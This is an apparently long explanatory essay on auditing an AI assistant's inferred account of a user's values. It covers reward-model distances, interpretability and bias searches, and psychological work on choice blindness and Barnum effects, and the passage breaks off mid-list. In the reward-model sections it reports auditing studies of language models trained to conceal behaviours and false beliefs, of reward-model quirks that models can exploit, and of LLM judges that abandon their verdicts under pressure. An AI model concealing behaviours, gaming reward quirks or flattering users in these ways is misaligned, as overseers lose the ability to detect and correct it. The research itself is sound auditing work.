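EPIC's first stage removes the shaping. In a simplified form that leaves out the choice of action, it replaces the reward R(s, s′) for moving from situation s to situation s′ with

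R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for all moves out of s, M is the average over all moves, and γ is the discount rate. For Sudden Ana's move into the new post, this gives 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5.

| Move in one year | Steady Ana | Sudden Ana | Either, after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the old job | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Old job to new post | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
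| Stay in the new post | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New post to old job | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

The second stage converts the correlation ρ between the two adjusted lists into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for lists that rise and fall in exact proportion and 1 for exact opposites. The two Anas are at distance 0, which is correct because the same advice suits both.

Gleave and colleagues also show how a distance can reveal an error before it affects behaviour. Suppose Ana values the freelance contract at 3, the senior post at 2 and her old job at 1, but a value model assigns them 3, 1 and 2. An assistant that uses this model picks the contract, as she would. If the client then withdraws the contract, the assistant keeps her in the old job, which she likes least. For this decision, the correlation between her values and the model's is 0.5, and so is the distance, even if the assistant has not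 yet made a mistake.

A small EPIC distance limits how much Ana could lose from an assistant that acts on the wrong reward function, even in an environment nobody has tested. But the limit is loose. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, it is at least 160 times the distance multiplied by the overall size of the rewards.

*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. The joint projects that turn out well only half the time show how. Suppose both value models score declining a project at 0. One scores the good outcome at +101 and the bad one at −99, so accepting averages +1 and Ana should accept. The other scores them at +99 and −101, so accepting averages −1 and she should decline. The correlation between the two models' scores is above 0.999 and the distance is about 0.006, yet the models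 lead to opposite choices on every project.

The STARC distances avoid this by also ignoring differences that average out in a given environment. They would give these two models the maximum distance. But the tester has to know the environment, and the result may not hold in another. For example, at a company where projects always turn out well, both models would rate accepting as Ana's better choice.

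EPIC also has a practical weakness, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), because its first stage evaluates a learned reward function outside its training data, where the function's scores are often inaccurate. Any distance also needs a reference point, and nobody has Ana's true reward function to use as one. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar models that developers trained in different ways and trusting the larger groups, since several methods reached a similar result. This agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a base model, because they may have inherited the same bias.

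### Features with names

A distance measures only how much two models differ. To find out what they differ about, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, the networks Movva and colleagues used to describe the differences between responses. These networks split a reward model's internal state into features that people can try to name.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model. They trained it on the internal states of a language model at the ends of sentences, using 50 million stretches of text. They then removed the language model's upper layers and gave every feature one weight, so that

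score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_Mw_M

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response. To name a feature, GPT-4o read passages that activated it and wrote a description.

One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, according to its description, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. A developer who thinks a feature counts for too much can lower its weight, which changes only the scores of responses that activate the feature. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weights of some safety features, scores on the target dataset shifted as intended and other scores hardly changed.

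This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, but it doesn't show that the names are right. The description of the calculation feature also covers "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which could fit many texts. *SAFER* (2025) describes a more demanding check. It picks out features that differ strongly between chosen and rejected responses and has GPT-4o rate how relevant they are to safety. It then uses those features to corrupt or clean the training data and tests whether the reward model changes accordingly.

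### Contribution and cause

Nadaf (2026) split up the scores of two widely used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. One tool in Nadaf's software library, *reward-lens*, applies the weight vector to the internal state after every layer, as if the network ended there. In Skywork, the gap between the preferred and the rejected response didn't reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, this happened earlier, on average between 64% and 78% of the way through, and where it happened varied more from pair to pair.

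Another tool, attribution, divides the score among the network's 64 components, two in each layer. In both models, one component in the last layer was nearly always among the ten largest contributors. This might suggest that the preference is located there.

Nadaf checked this by patching, which means replacing what one component computed for the preferred response with what it computed for the rejected one, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring how much the score changes. The size of a component's contribution was a poor guide to its causal effect. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one pair of responses in Skywork, the three largest contributions came from the last three layers (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but patching had its largest effect in the first layer, at 30 points.

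Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can make up for a late component, while everything downstream depends on the early ones. The patching covered only one pair per category and model, six in all, so the averages could easily change with more data. Still, these cases are enough to show that a large contribution can't be taken as evidence of a large effect.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the internal state that correspond to concepts, by comparing texts that differ, for example, in how much they hedge. For these directions, observation and intervention agreed. Across the six concepts, the more closely a direction aligned with Skywork's weight vector, the more the score rose when the program added some of that direction to the state. But this may be little more than arithmetic, because adding a direction that points the same way as the weights must raise the score unless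 a later layer alters what was added.

It is also unclear whether the directions represent the concepts they are named after. The "confidence" and "hedging" directions both raised Skywork's score, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. When Nadaf compared actual texts, Skywork scored the more confident versions lower, though this test used only two pairs.

### Changing the behaviour an explanation names

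A better test of an explanation is to change the thing it names and see whether the score moves as predicted. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. A language model looks at two responses and names behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. A second language model, told to change nothing else, adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. The paper then uses the results to train the first model further, rewarding explanations for which both scores moved as predicted.

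For the best combination of explainer and reward model, the explanations predicted which response the reward model preferred in 92% of cases. Adding the behaviour named in the explanation raised the score in 65% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 59%, and both edits had the predicted effect in only 48%. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would have passed both tests. So the explanations contain information about causes, but far less than the 92% suggests. As with people, an explanation can predict well by naming something that merely accompanies the cause. Some of the failures may also come from the editing, since it is hard to change one behaviour in a text without changing anything else.

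He and colleagues also tried to use the explanations to repair a reward model. They found six superficial behaviours it seemed to favour, including padding and formal wording, added them to rejected responses and trained the model on the results. Its average score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations themselves contributed perhaps 2.5 points of the gain.

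*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used similar edits to search for preferences that nobody had thought of. Its program proposes attributes, tests them with paired rewrites, keeps those that the reward model scores higher and a stronger language model rates lower, and then tries variations of them. In a later Skywork model, which led a standard benchmark at the time, one search started from "minor spelling or typographical errors" and ended at triple spaces between words, which raised the score. The model also gave much higher scores to answers that invented details about events that never happened. Of 17 suspected biases, ten held up on new data.

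Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence.

### Planting a preference and looking for it

All these methods can miss things, and a tester can find out how often by planting a preference and looking for it. Wang and colleagues altered a reward model's scores so that it favoured responses with one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. The first step of their search could still suggest the right feature when they added enough random noise to nearly hide the preference. It did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. Each setting had only ten trials, but the pattern makes sense, because neither a search nor Ana's record of refusals can reveal a preference about something that never varies.

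A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) reports a search for superficial cues in a collection of human preferences that recovered several known biases without any hints. In one part of the collection, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant, but that result doesn't show whether there were no cues to find or the method's vocabulary couldn't describe them.

In a blind audit, the investigator has to find something that another person planted. Published blind audits mostly concern language models rather than reward models, but they test many of the same tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit to it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, using different tools in different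 runs, and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which did not look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and a tool that altered internal states to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%. Some tools for inspecting internal states did help with the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from examples of the behaviour were harder to audit, and they are probably more like systems that pick up an unintended tendency in ordinary training.

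Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, failed to separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger agent might do better, since the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is well behind those of late 2026. For now, though, the audit gives little support to the idea that an investigator can tell what a model's aims are just by reading a list of named features.

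Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself looks more promising. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a test on a language model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to hide them. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The method compares the probabilities that the model and a reference model assign to tokens, and lists the tokens that stand out. The list included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the beliefs. The method works best when an auditor has a good reference model and the hidden preference involves distinctive words, which a value such as independence may not have.

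### What the features mean to one person

A feature labelled "honesty" may not match what Ana means by honesty, even if changing it moves the reward model's score as predicted. To her, honesty may mean telling a client early that a delivery will be late, while the feature responds to phrases such as "to be frank". She could check by sorting new messages into honest and dishonest ones and comparing her answers with the feature's activity. The messages would have to include honest ones without such phrases and dishonest ones with them, because otherwise both meanings would fit her answers equally well.

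Named features also give an incomplete account of a reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports that some responses lay far from every preference dimension its method could identify, and that it remained uncertain how the reward model scored them. If the named features omit something Ana cares about, a list of them could give her false confidence.

Most reward models don't describe any one person's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers and 40 prefer gentle ones. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives blunt answers an advantage of about 0.41 points, whoever the user is. An inspection could correctly show that the model favours bluntness without showing whether Ana agrees with the 60 or the 40.

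A developer could keep the shared features and learn separate weights for Ana. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) show that a small scoring network on top of 256 selected directions can compete with much larger reward models after training on about a thousand labelled examples. A company can easily collect that many comparisons, but it is a lot to ask of one person. The selected directions would also come from other people's preferences, so they might not capture a concern peculiar to Ana.

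### Inspecting an assistant's picture of its user

An assistant like Ana's may not use a reward model of her. Its inferences about her may be in a memory file, in the messages it looks up before replying, or only in its internal states while it works. A memory file is the easiest to inspect, because Ana can read it. She can look for false lines and for inferences recorded as if she had stated them. But reading the file doesn't show whether the assistant acts on it.

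Ana can test that by editing the file. Suppose the assistant drafts 20 replies to the same invented job offer and declines in 18 of them. She then replaces "values independence" with "was avoiding her manager", leaves everything else unchanged and asks for 20 new drafts. If the assistant now declines in only five, the line affects how it replies. She should also change an irrelevant line, such as her favourite tea, to see how much the drafts vary anyway.

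If the assistant still declines in 17 drafts, the line probably has little influence. The assistant may be rereading Ana's old messages and reaching the same conclusion again, or it may decline because of a general habit of keeping her calendar clear. Ana could distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with the old messages withheld. None of this would show that either line is true of her.

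Internal states are harder to inspect. Researchers often use a probe, a small program trained to read one kind of information from them. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* describes probes that estimate what feedback a language model has learned, which the researchers could compare with the feedback it had actually received. There is no such record of Ana's values. A developer could train a probe on invented users with assigned values, then apply it to the assistant while it handles her mail. The probe might indicate that the assistant represents her as someone who prizes independence. To find out whether this representation affects the assistant's replies, the developer would have to alter it and see whether the drafts change, as with the memory file.

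Ana can't do this herself unless the assistant runs on an open model. Nadaf notes that no tool that needs a reward model's weights can be used on the ones companies keep private. She can edit her profile herself, but for the rest she depends on the developer or an outside auditor the developer has given access.

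## Why is "yes, that is me" weak evidence?

Ana can read the assistant's account of her and say whether it fits, even without access to the assistant's files. This is the easiest test of a value model and probably the first that most people would try. Suppose she reads that she cares most about not depending on anyone, thinks back over the year and says, "Yes, that is me." Her answer would be strong evidence if she could directly observe the reasons for her refusals and compare them with the assistant's version, but psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can do this.

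### Where people's reasons come from

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers had influenced people in a known way and could compare their reports with what had really happened. In one, people wrote essays against their own opinion and then moved towards the position they had argued for. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the essay writers named their new opinion, apparently without noticing that they had changed their minds. A control group had no trouble remembering its earlier opinion.

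The best-known experiment used four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choice by differences they believed they saw between the pairs.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often apply an everyday theory about what usually causes such choices, rather than consulting a memory of how they made theirs. Quality is a plausible reason for picking stockings and position isn't, so people mention quality. On this view, people explain a choice correctly when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, but even then they have inferred it rather than observed it.

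This makes Ana's agreement less independent of the assistant than it looks, because language models have learned the same everyday theories. "She turned down shared projects because she values independence" would sound plausible to almost anyone, including Ana, whether or not it was the reason. If she checks the sentence by asking whether it makes sense, she is mostly repeating the assistant's reasoning.

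*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes this bleak reading, arguing that people who cite the stockings against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper can be wrong about why she picked a pair but right that she likes it. Similarly, Ana may not know what caused last year's refusals but still know that she hates waiting for other people's work. The assistant's message makes both kinds of claim, and a single "yes" covers them all.

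### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that nobody was running a research programme to continue it. By then they had used a card trick to begin one themselves.

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes an experiment in which participants saw photographs of two women and chose the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Some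 participants justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

The false explanations also sounded like true ones. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers compared the reasons people gave for swapped and genuine choices on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotion, and found no significant difference. So if Ana supports her "yes" with a vivid and confident story, that adds little evidence that the AI inferred her values correctly.

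People don't care much about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were general principles for some people and issues then in the Swedish news for others. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Somebody who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor emails on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be allowed to. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of them to reversed statements.

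Participants immediately noticed 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues, and 69% of them accepted at least one of their two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. Their original opinions were not weak, since the average undetected reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale.

People caught reversals more often when they had rated the statement more strongly, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. People who said their moral opinions were strong in general were no better at catching them than other people. So Ana's "yes" probably deserves more trust on a question she already feels strongly about, but her general confidence that she knows her own mind probably deserves little.

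Some people may notice a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this from people's pupils and behaviour. That is reassuring about human self-knowledge, but it doesn't help an assistant that receives only the "yes".

### Raters, AI judges and reward models

Wu tried the card trick on the kind of comparisons that reward models depend on. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. They often then had to justify their choice on a second page that showed only one response. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants detected 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

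One pair of responses addressed why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The second page showed the other response, which described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised this as "specific and accurate".

That case is less typical than one might think from the 91%. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to sort the 200 justifications by the response they drew on. Only 42 clearly drew on the swapped text. Another 69 matched the response the person had really chosen, even though the person hadn't objected to the swap, and 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to random,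 and the second page gave them nothing to compare. Ana knows far more about her own career than these people knew about Lucifer. But an assistant that tells her what she prefers and waits for her to agree puts her in roughly the position of someone reading Wu's second page.

Wu also tested whether language models would make better judges. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of responses and gave reasons. The experimenter then thanked each model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called one response unhelpful and repetitive, then called it focused and clear after being told it had preferred that response.

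Some of the models that resisted did so only because they could reread their own reasons. When the first answer contained just the letter of the chosen response, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also became significantly easier to fool. Six still resisted almost every time. Open pressure worked on almost all the models. The experimenter correctly named the model's choice, then said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may differ for current models. A model that abandons its verdict this easily would be a weak check on Ana's assistant, especially if the assistant argued back.

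Wu's last experiment tested the effect of wrong labels in the training data. Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of about 160,000 comparisons, then trained two reward models on them, with 86 million and two billion parameters. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate of the effect. Under this formula, a score gap of 1.5 means an 82% preference for the first response. If a tenth of the labels are swapped, the first response wins in 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 75%, of the records, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.12. The table continues this calculation and compares it with the accuracy that Wu's smaller model lost on test pairs with unswapped labels.

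| Labels swapped | Gap implied by the formula | Accuracy lost by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | – |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.52 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, so the gap between the scores can shrink a lot before the order changes. In Wu's measurements, the average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, but a developer who tracked only held-out accuracy would hardly have noticed.

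The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Language models also accepted a false report of their choice most readily when the call was close. Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. Models trained on labels that were half wrong, and so contained no information, picked no better than chance. Yet their scores for the picked responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so the problem could not be detected from the scores.

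Wu's raters made their choices before the trick, and an ordinary rating site would have recorded them correctly, so none of this shows that real datasets are full of swapped labels. But mistakes on this scale do happen. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed which response was rated higher in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the release. If Ana's assistant trains on her every "yes" as a confirmed preference, a good accuracy score won't show how many of those answers were merely polite.

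### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

Ana might also agree because the account would suit nearly everybody. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave people generic personality descriptions and told them the descriptions were written for them individually. They rated the descriptions as highly accurate. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. People in such an experiment would probably also rate "You value your independence, but you also want others to recognise your work" as accurate.

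*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) tested the effect with predictions that supposedly came from an AI. The 238 participants gave their date and place of birth, took a short personality test and invested an imaginary $10,000 over ten rounds of a game. Each then read three predictions about their future as an investor, supposedly based on an AI's analysis of their behaviour, on astrology and on their personality type. But the researchers had fixed the content in advance. A random half read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

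Participants rated the predictions on seven-point scales. The flattering ones averaged 4.89 for validity and 5.18 for how personal they seemed, while the unflattering ones averaged 3.70 on both. People rated the AI's predictions about two thirds of a point more valid than the astrological ones, but those who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. Enjoying analytical thinking and being good at it did not reliably make people more skeptical of the predictions.

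Nobody in the study received a genuine prediction, so it can't show how much higher a true account would have scored. It does show that readers can give a text that has nothing to do with them 5 out of 7 for "this is about me". The gap between the two groups also matters for Ana. "You care about independence" is a compliment, "you were too tired" is less flattering, and "you were avoiding your manager" is the least flattering. She may well agree most readily with the compliment, whichever explanation is true.

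People who use chatbots as fortune-tellers judge them in a similar way. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 23,000 posts and comments on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 32 users and professional diviners. Most commenters who took a clear position believed the readings, often because the text fitted their lives so far. Some users check a reading by asking again or by comparing several models. Neither check catches a Barnum description, which is general enough to fit almost anyone, because every model can produce one every time. A better test would be to enter a stranger's birthday and see whether that reading fits just as well.

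### Twenty people meet their value models

Yun and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI's account of their values. Twenty people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with a bot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. The researchers instructed Day to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values in its instructions. The participants also filled in a standard questionnaire with 57 questions, three for each of 19 values, on a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

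On average, the model's answer matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, and a program that gave everybody typical answers would probably do better than that. Across the values, the model's scores correlated with the participants' own at about 0.58, though part of this may reflect priorities that nearly everyone shares. The model also tended to overstate how much people cared about directing their own lives and understate how much they cared about tradition, which is a reason to be wary when an assistant says its user prizes independence.

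Participants then saw two charts of their values without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the AI. Fifteen said the questionnaire's chart was more like them, and five chose the AI's. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 agreed that AI can understand human values. That belief is about AI in general and is weak evidence of how accurate the AI's charts were. For most of the 13, the AI's chart must have contained many errors compared with their own questionnaire answers.

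One participant, a doctoral student, had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of his country being secure and stable. Answering for him, the AI gave it a 2, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in the chats. When he read the explanation, he began to agree: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's judgement. He may really never think about national security, but people seldom think about things they take for granted, such as clean tap water, and would still mind a great deal if they lost them. The AI had wrongly inferred that he didn't care about the subject because he hadn't mentioned it, and its fluent explanation encouraged him to make the same mistake.

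For another participant, the AI answered the same question with a 5, as he had himself. It reasoned from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school, and he was struck by how precise it was. Both men accepted the AI's explanation, although its answer was the same as one man's and three points away from the other's, so their acceptance didn't show whether the AI had matched their own answers.

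Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, add that several participants noticed this bias in themselves as it happened but still revised their view of themselves. Whether such revisions last is a separate question. It would be worrying if they did, because an AI's account of people would look more and more accurate as they grew to fit it.

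### Testing approval with foils

A tester can check how informative a person's approval is by mixing deliberately wrong accounts of their values, known as foils, with the AI's real one. If Ana approves of the foils too, her approval of the real account is very weak evidence that it is correct.

Yun and colleagues did this in another part of their study. Participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. One answer came from a language model that imitated the participant using the chats, and another from a model that had only the questionnaire scores. The other two were foils, one from a model with random values and one from a model with values opposite to the participant's. Two of the questions were the same for everyone, and participants had written the other three themselves as things they would ask a possible friend,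 such as "What does love mean to you?"

| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or freedom | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On the personal questions, participants rated the imitation based on their chats at 4.83 and its opposite at 2.27. That is real evidence, because Barnum descriptions alone wouldn't produce such a gap. But the gap shrinks as the alternative gets closer to the truth. Random values, some of which will be right by luck, scored 3.70. The imitation based on the questionnaire scored just 0.21 points below the one based on chats, even though the two sources had led to identical answers on fewer than a third of the 57 questions. Approval can therefore rule out an account that gets the person's values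 backwards, but it is a poor guide to which of two partly correct accounts is closer.

Even the larger gap may not be entirely about values. The ratings didn't separate an answer's content from its wording, and only the imitation based on the chats had the participant's own phrasing to copy. Some participants said they agreed with an answer but would never put it that way. The doctoral student gave top marks to both the answer that imitated him and its supposed opposite because he found that they didn't contradict each other.

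Ana's rival accounts are all plausible. She could easily reject a profile that said she loves large teams, but that wouldn't help her tell whether the cause is independence, tiredness or a difficult manager. A harder test would give her four paragraphs of equal length and polish, each quoting her messages, and have her choose one before she learns which the assistant believes. She would pick the assistant's version by luck one time in four. Over five separate claims about her, she would match the assistant on at least four by luck only about once in 64 attempts.

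The foils would have to be as flattering as the assistant's account, or Ana might choose the nicest one. If she picked the assistant's account, that would show that it appeals to her more than the foils do, but she and the assistant could still have been misled by the same everyday theory.

### What only the person can supply

Ana still has evidence that no assistant can get from her messages. One participant in the chatbot study pointed out that she had talked to Day mostly about her job, which was only one part of her life. Another compared herself to the moon, with a dark side that the chats never showed. If Ana has never written about the business partner who left her with his debts, an assistant won't learn about him from her mailbox, but she can tell it about him in one sentence.

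The participants' objections were often better than the AI's inferences. The AI inferred that one man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. He had rated wealth 5 out of 6 and called the reasoning "super forced". One woman had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the AI gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed by others. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't much care what people thought of her. Another participant noticed that the AI had also confused private shame with public image in his results. When two people independently report the same mistake, a developer learns something about the model as well as about them, and this value was indeed among those on which the AI and the participants agreed least.

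The questionnaire was also an imperfect measure of participants' values. One participant realized from the AI's explanations that she had misread some questions. Another, who is Korean, said that people in her culture tend to choose the middle of a scale and that she might answer more boldly next time. A third hesitated over "secure and stable" because she was afraid of sounding like a Republican. Participants' answers to the three questions about freedom to decide one's own actions, the value closest to Ana's independence, had an internal consistency of only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. Some of the disagreement between the AI and the participants must therefore come from how participants answered the questionnaire, and some of the people who preferred the AI's chart may have been right to.

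A disagreement can also reveal a distinction that neither the person nor the AI had made. One woman gave herself a 5 for caring about nature, and the AI gave her a 2. She thought this was fair in a way, because she cared a lot but did little about it. Her reply is more informative than a plain "yes" or "no" because it separates what she feels from what she acts on.

A bare "no" can be weak evidence too. Lee's participants tended to reject the unflattering predictions, even though these were exactly as well supported as the flattering ones, so people may also reject a true account because they don't like it. The reason people give is usually more useful than their yes or no. If Ana writes down why she refused the four options before she reads the assistant's version, its wording can't shape hers. If she then says, "No, I'd have joined both projects if the calls had been in the morning," somebody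 can test that reason by offering her a project with morning calls.

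## Can the AI's account change the values it describes?

Reading the assistant's explanation could change what Ana values, which is another reason for her to write down her own first. Suppose she reads that she cares most about not depending on anyone. A year later she is freelancing, turns down every joint project and says independence matters to her more than anything. The assistant's account now fits her choices, her words and her considered opinion, but this could have come about in at least three ways.

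Ana may have discovered a value. She had been protecting her independence for years, and the assistant gave her a word for it. Or she may have made a vague concern definite. Shared work had always made her uneasy, and the unease could have become a wish for more reliable colleagues if the assistant hadn't told her that she valued independence. Or she may have acquired the value because the assistant told her she had it. She was only tired, but she believed the assistant and arranged her life accordingly, which made the claim true. A test at the end of the year would give the same result in all three cases.

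### Putting a concern into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought the line between describing a value and shaping it is blurred for everyone. His central idea here is strong evaluation, which means judging one's desires as worthy or unworthy, not just as strong or weak. Ana makes a strong evaluation if she notices she wants to refuse a project and asks whether the wish is dignified or cowardly. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to Taylor's 1976 essay "Responsibility for Self", which he later revised as "What is Human Agency?".

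Ana needs words like "dignified" and "cowardly" to ask that question, and Taylor held that such words do more than label a feeling that was already complete. When a person finds a new way to express what matters to her, her sense of what matters changes slightly. But he also held that she can get it wrong, because the words have to fit something she already felt, however dimly. If Ana's unease was really about unreliable colleagues and she calls it a love of independence, she has misdescribed it. She may find this out when she works alone and feels the same unease with her first unreliable client.

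If Taylor is right, there may have been no completely correct account of Ana for the assistant to find, although many accounts would still have been false. But his view doesn't provide a way to test an account. A person can feel that everything has become clear whether she has found the right words or deceived herself.

### What a patient's "yes" was worth to Freud

Psychoanalysts faced this problem long before chatbots existed. An analyst offers a patient a "construction", an account of forgotten events and hidden motives, and then has to judge whether it is right. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud apparently wrote his 1937 paper of that name in response to criticism of analysts' interpretations, and he began by asking how much weight to give a patient's "yes" or "no". *Konstruktionen in der Analyse* (2021), a commentary on the paper, describes a critic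 Freud introduces at the start, who complains that analysts play "heads I win, tails you lose" because they treat a patient's agreement as confirmation and disagreement as mere resistance. The same complaint would apply to an assistant that attributed Ana's "no" to self-deception.

Freud replied that neither answer is worth much alone. He counted a "yes" only if the patient went on to produce new memories that completed and extended the construction. Gagnon (1967) reports that later analysts commonly felt something similar: a correct construction brings up more repressed material, while an incorrect one has no effect and leaves no false insight behind.

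This is a better standard than bare agreement. If the independence account reminds Ana of her former business partner, she has added something of her own. But people in choice-blindness experiments also gave new reasons for choices they had never made, so Ana should check what the manager account reminds her of too. If it brings back three unpleasant meetings with her manager, her new memories don't favour either account.

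Von Eckardt (1983), in *Adolf Grünbaum*, quotes Freud as writing that patients often fail to recollect what they repressed, and that an "assured conviction" of the truth of the analyst's construction then has the same therapeutic result as a recovered memory. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts from Must Read Books & Articles on Mental Health Topics*, Freud compared the analyst to an archaeologist, who may not know whether an object belongs to the layer where it was found or was carried down by a later disturbance. A conviction that appears only after the analyst has supplied it could easily come from the analysis rather than from the patient's past.

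### Grünbaum's argument, premise by premise

Twenty years earlier, Freud himself had raised the most serious objection, that if patients improve because they trust the analyst, the analyst's discoveries about them may be products of suggestion. He replied that a doctor can easily make a patient believe a theory, but that this belief doesn't affect the illness. He argued that the patient's conflicts will be resolved only if the ideas he receives "tally with what is real in him".

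The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument. In Von Eckardt's account of it, the reasoning comes to this:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give a patient correct insight into the unconscious causes of his neurosis.
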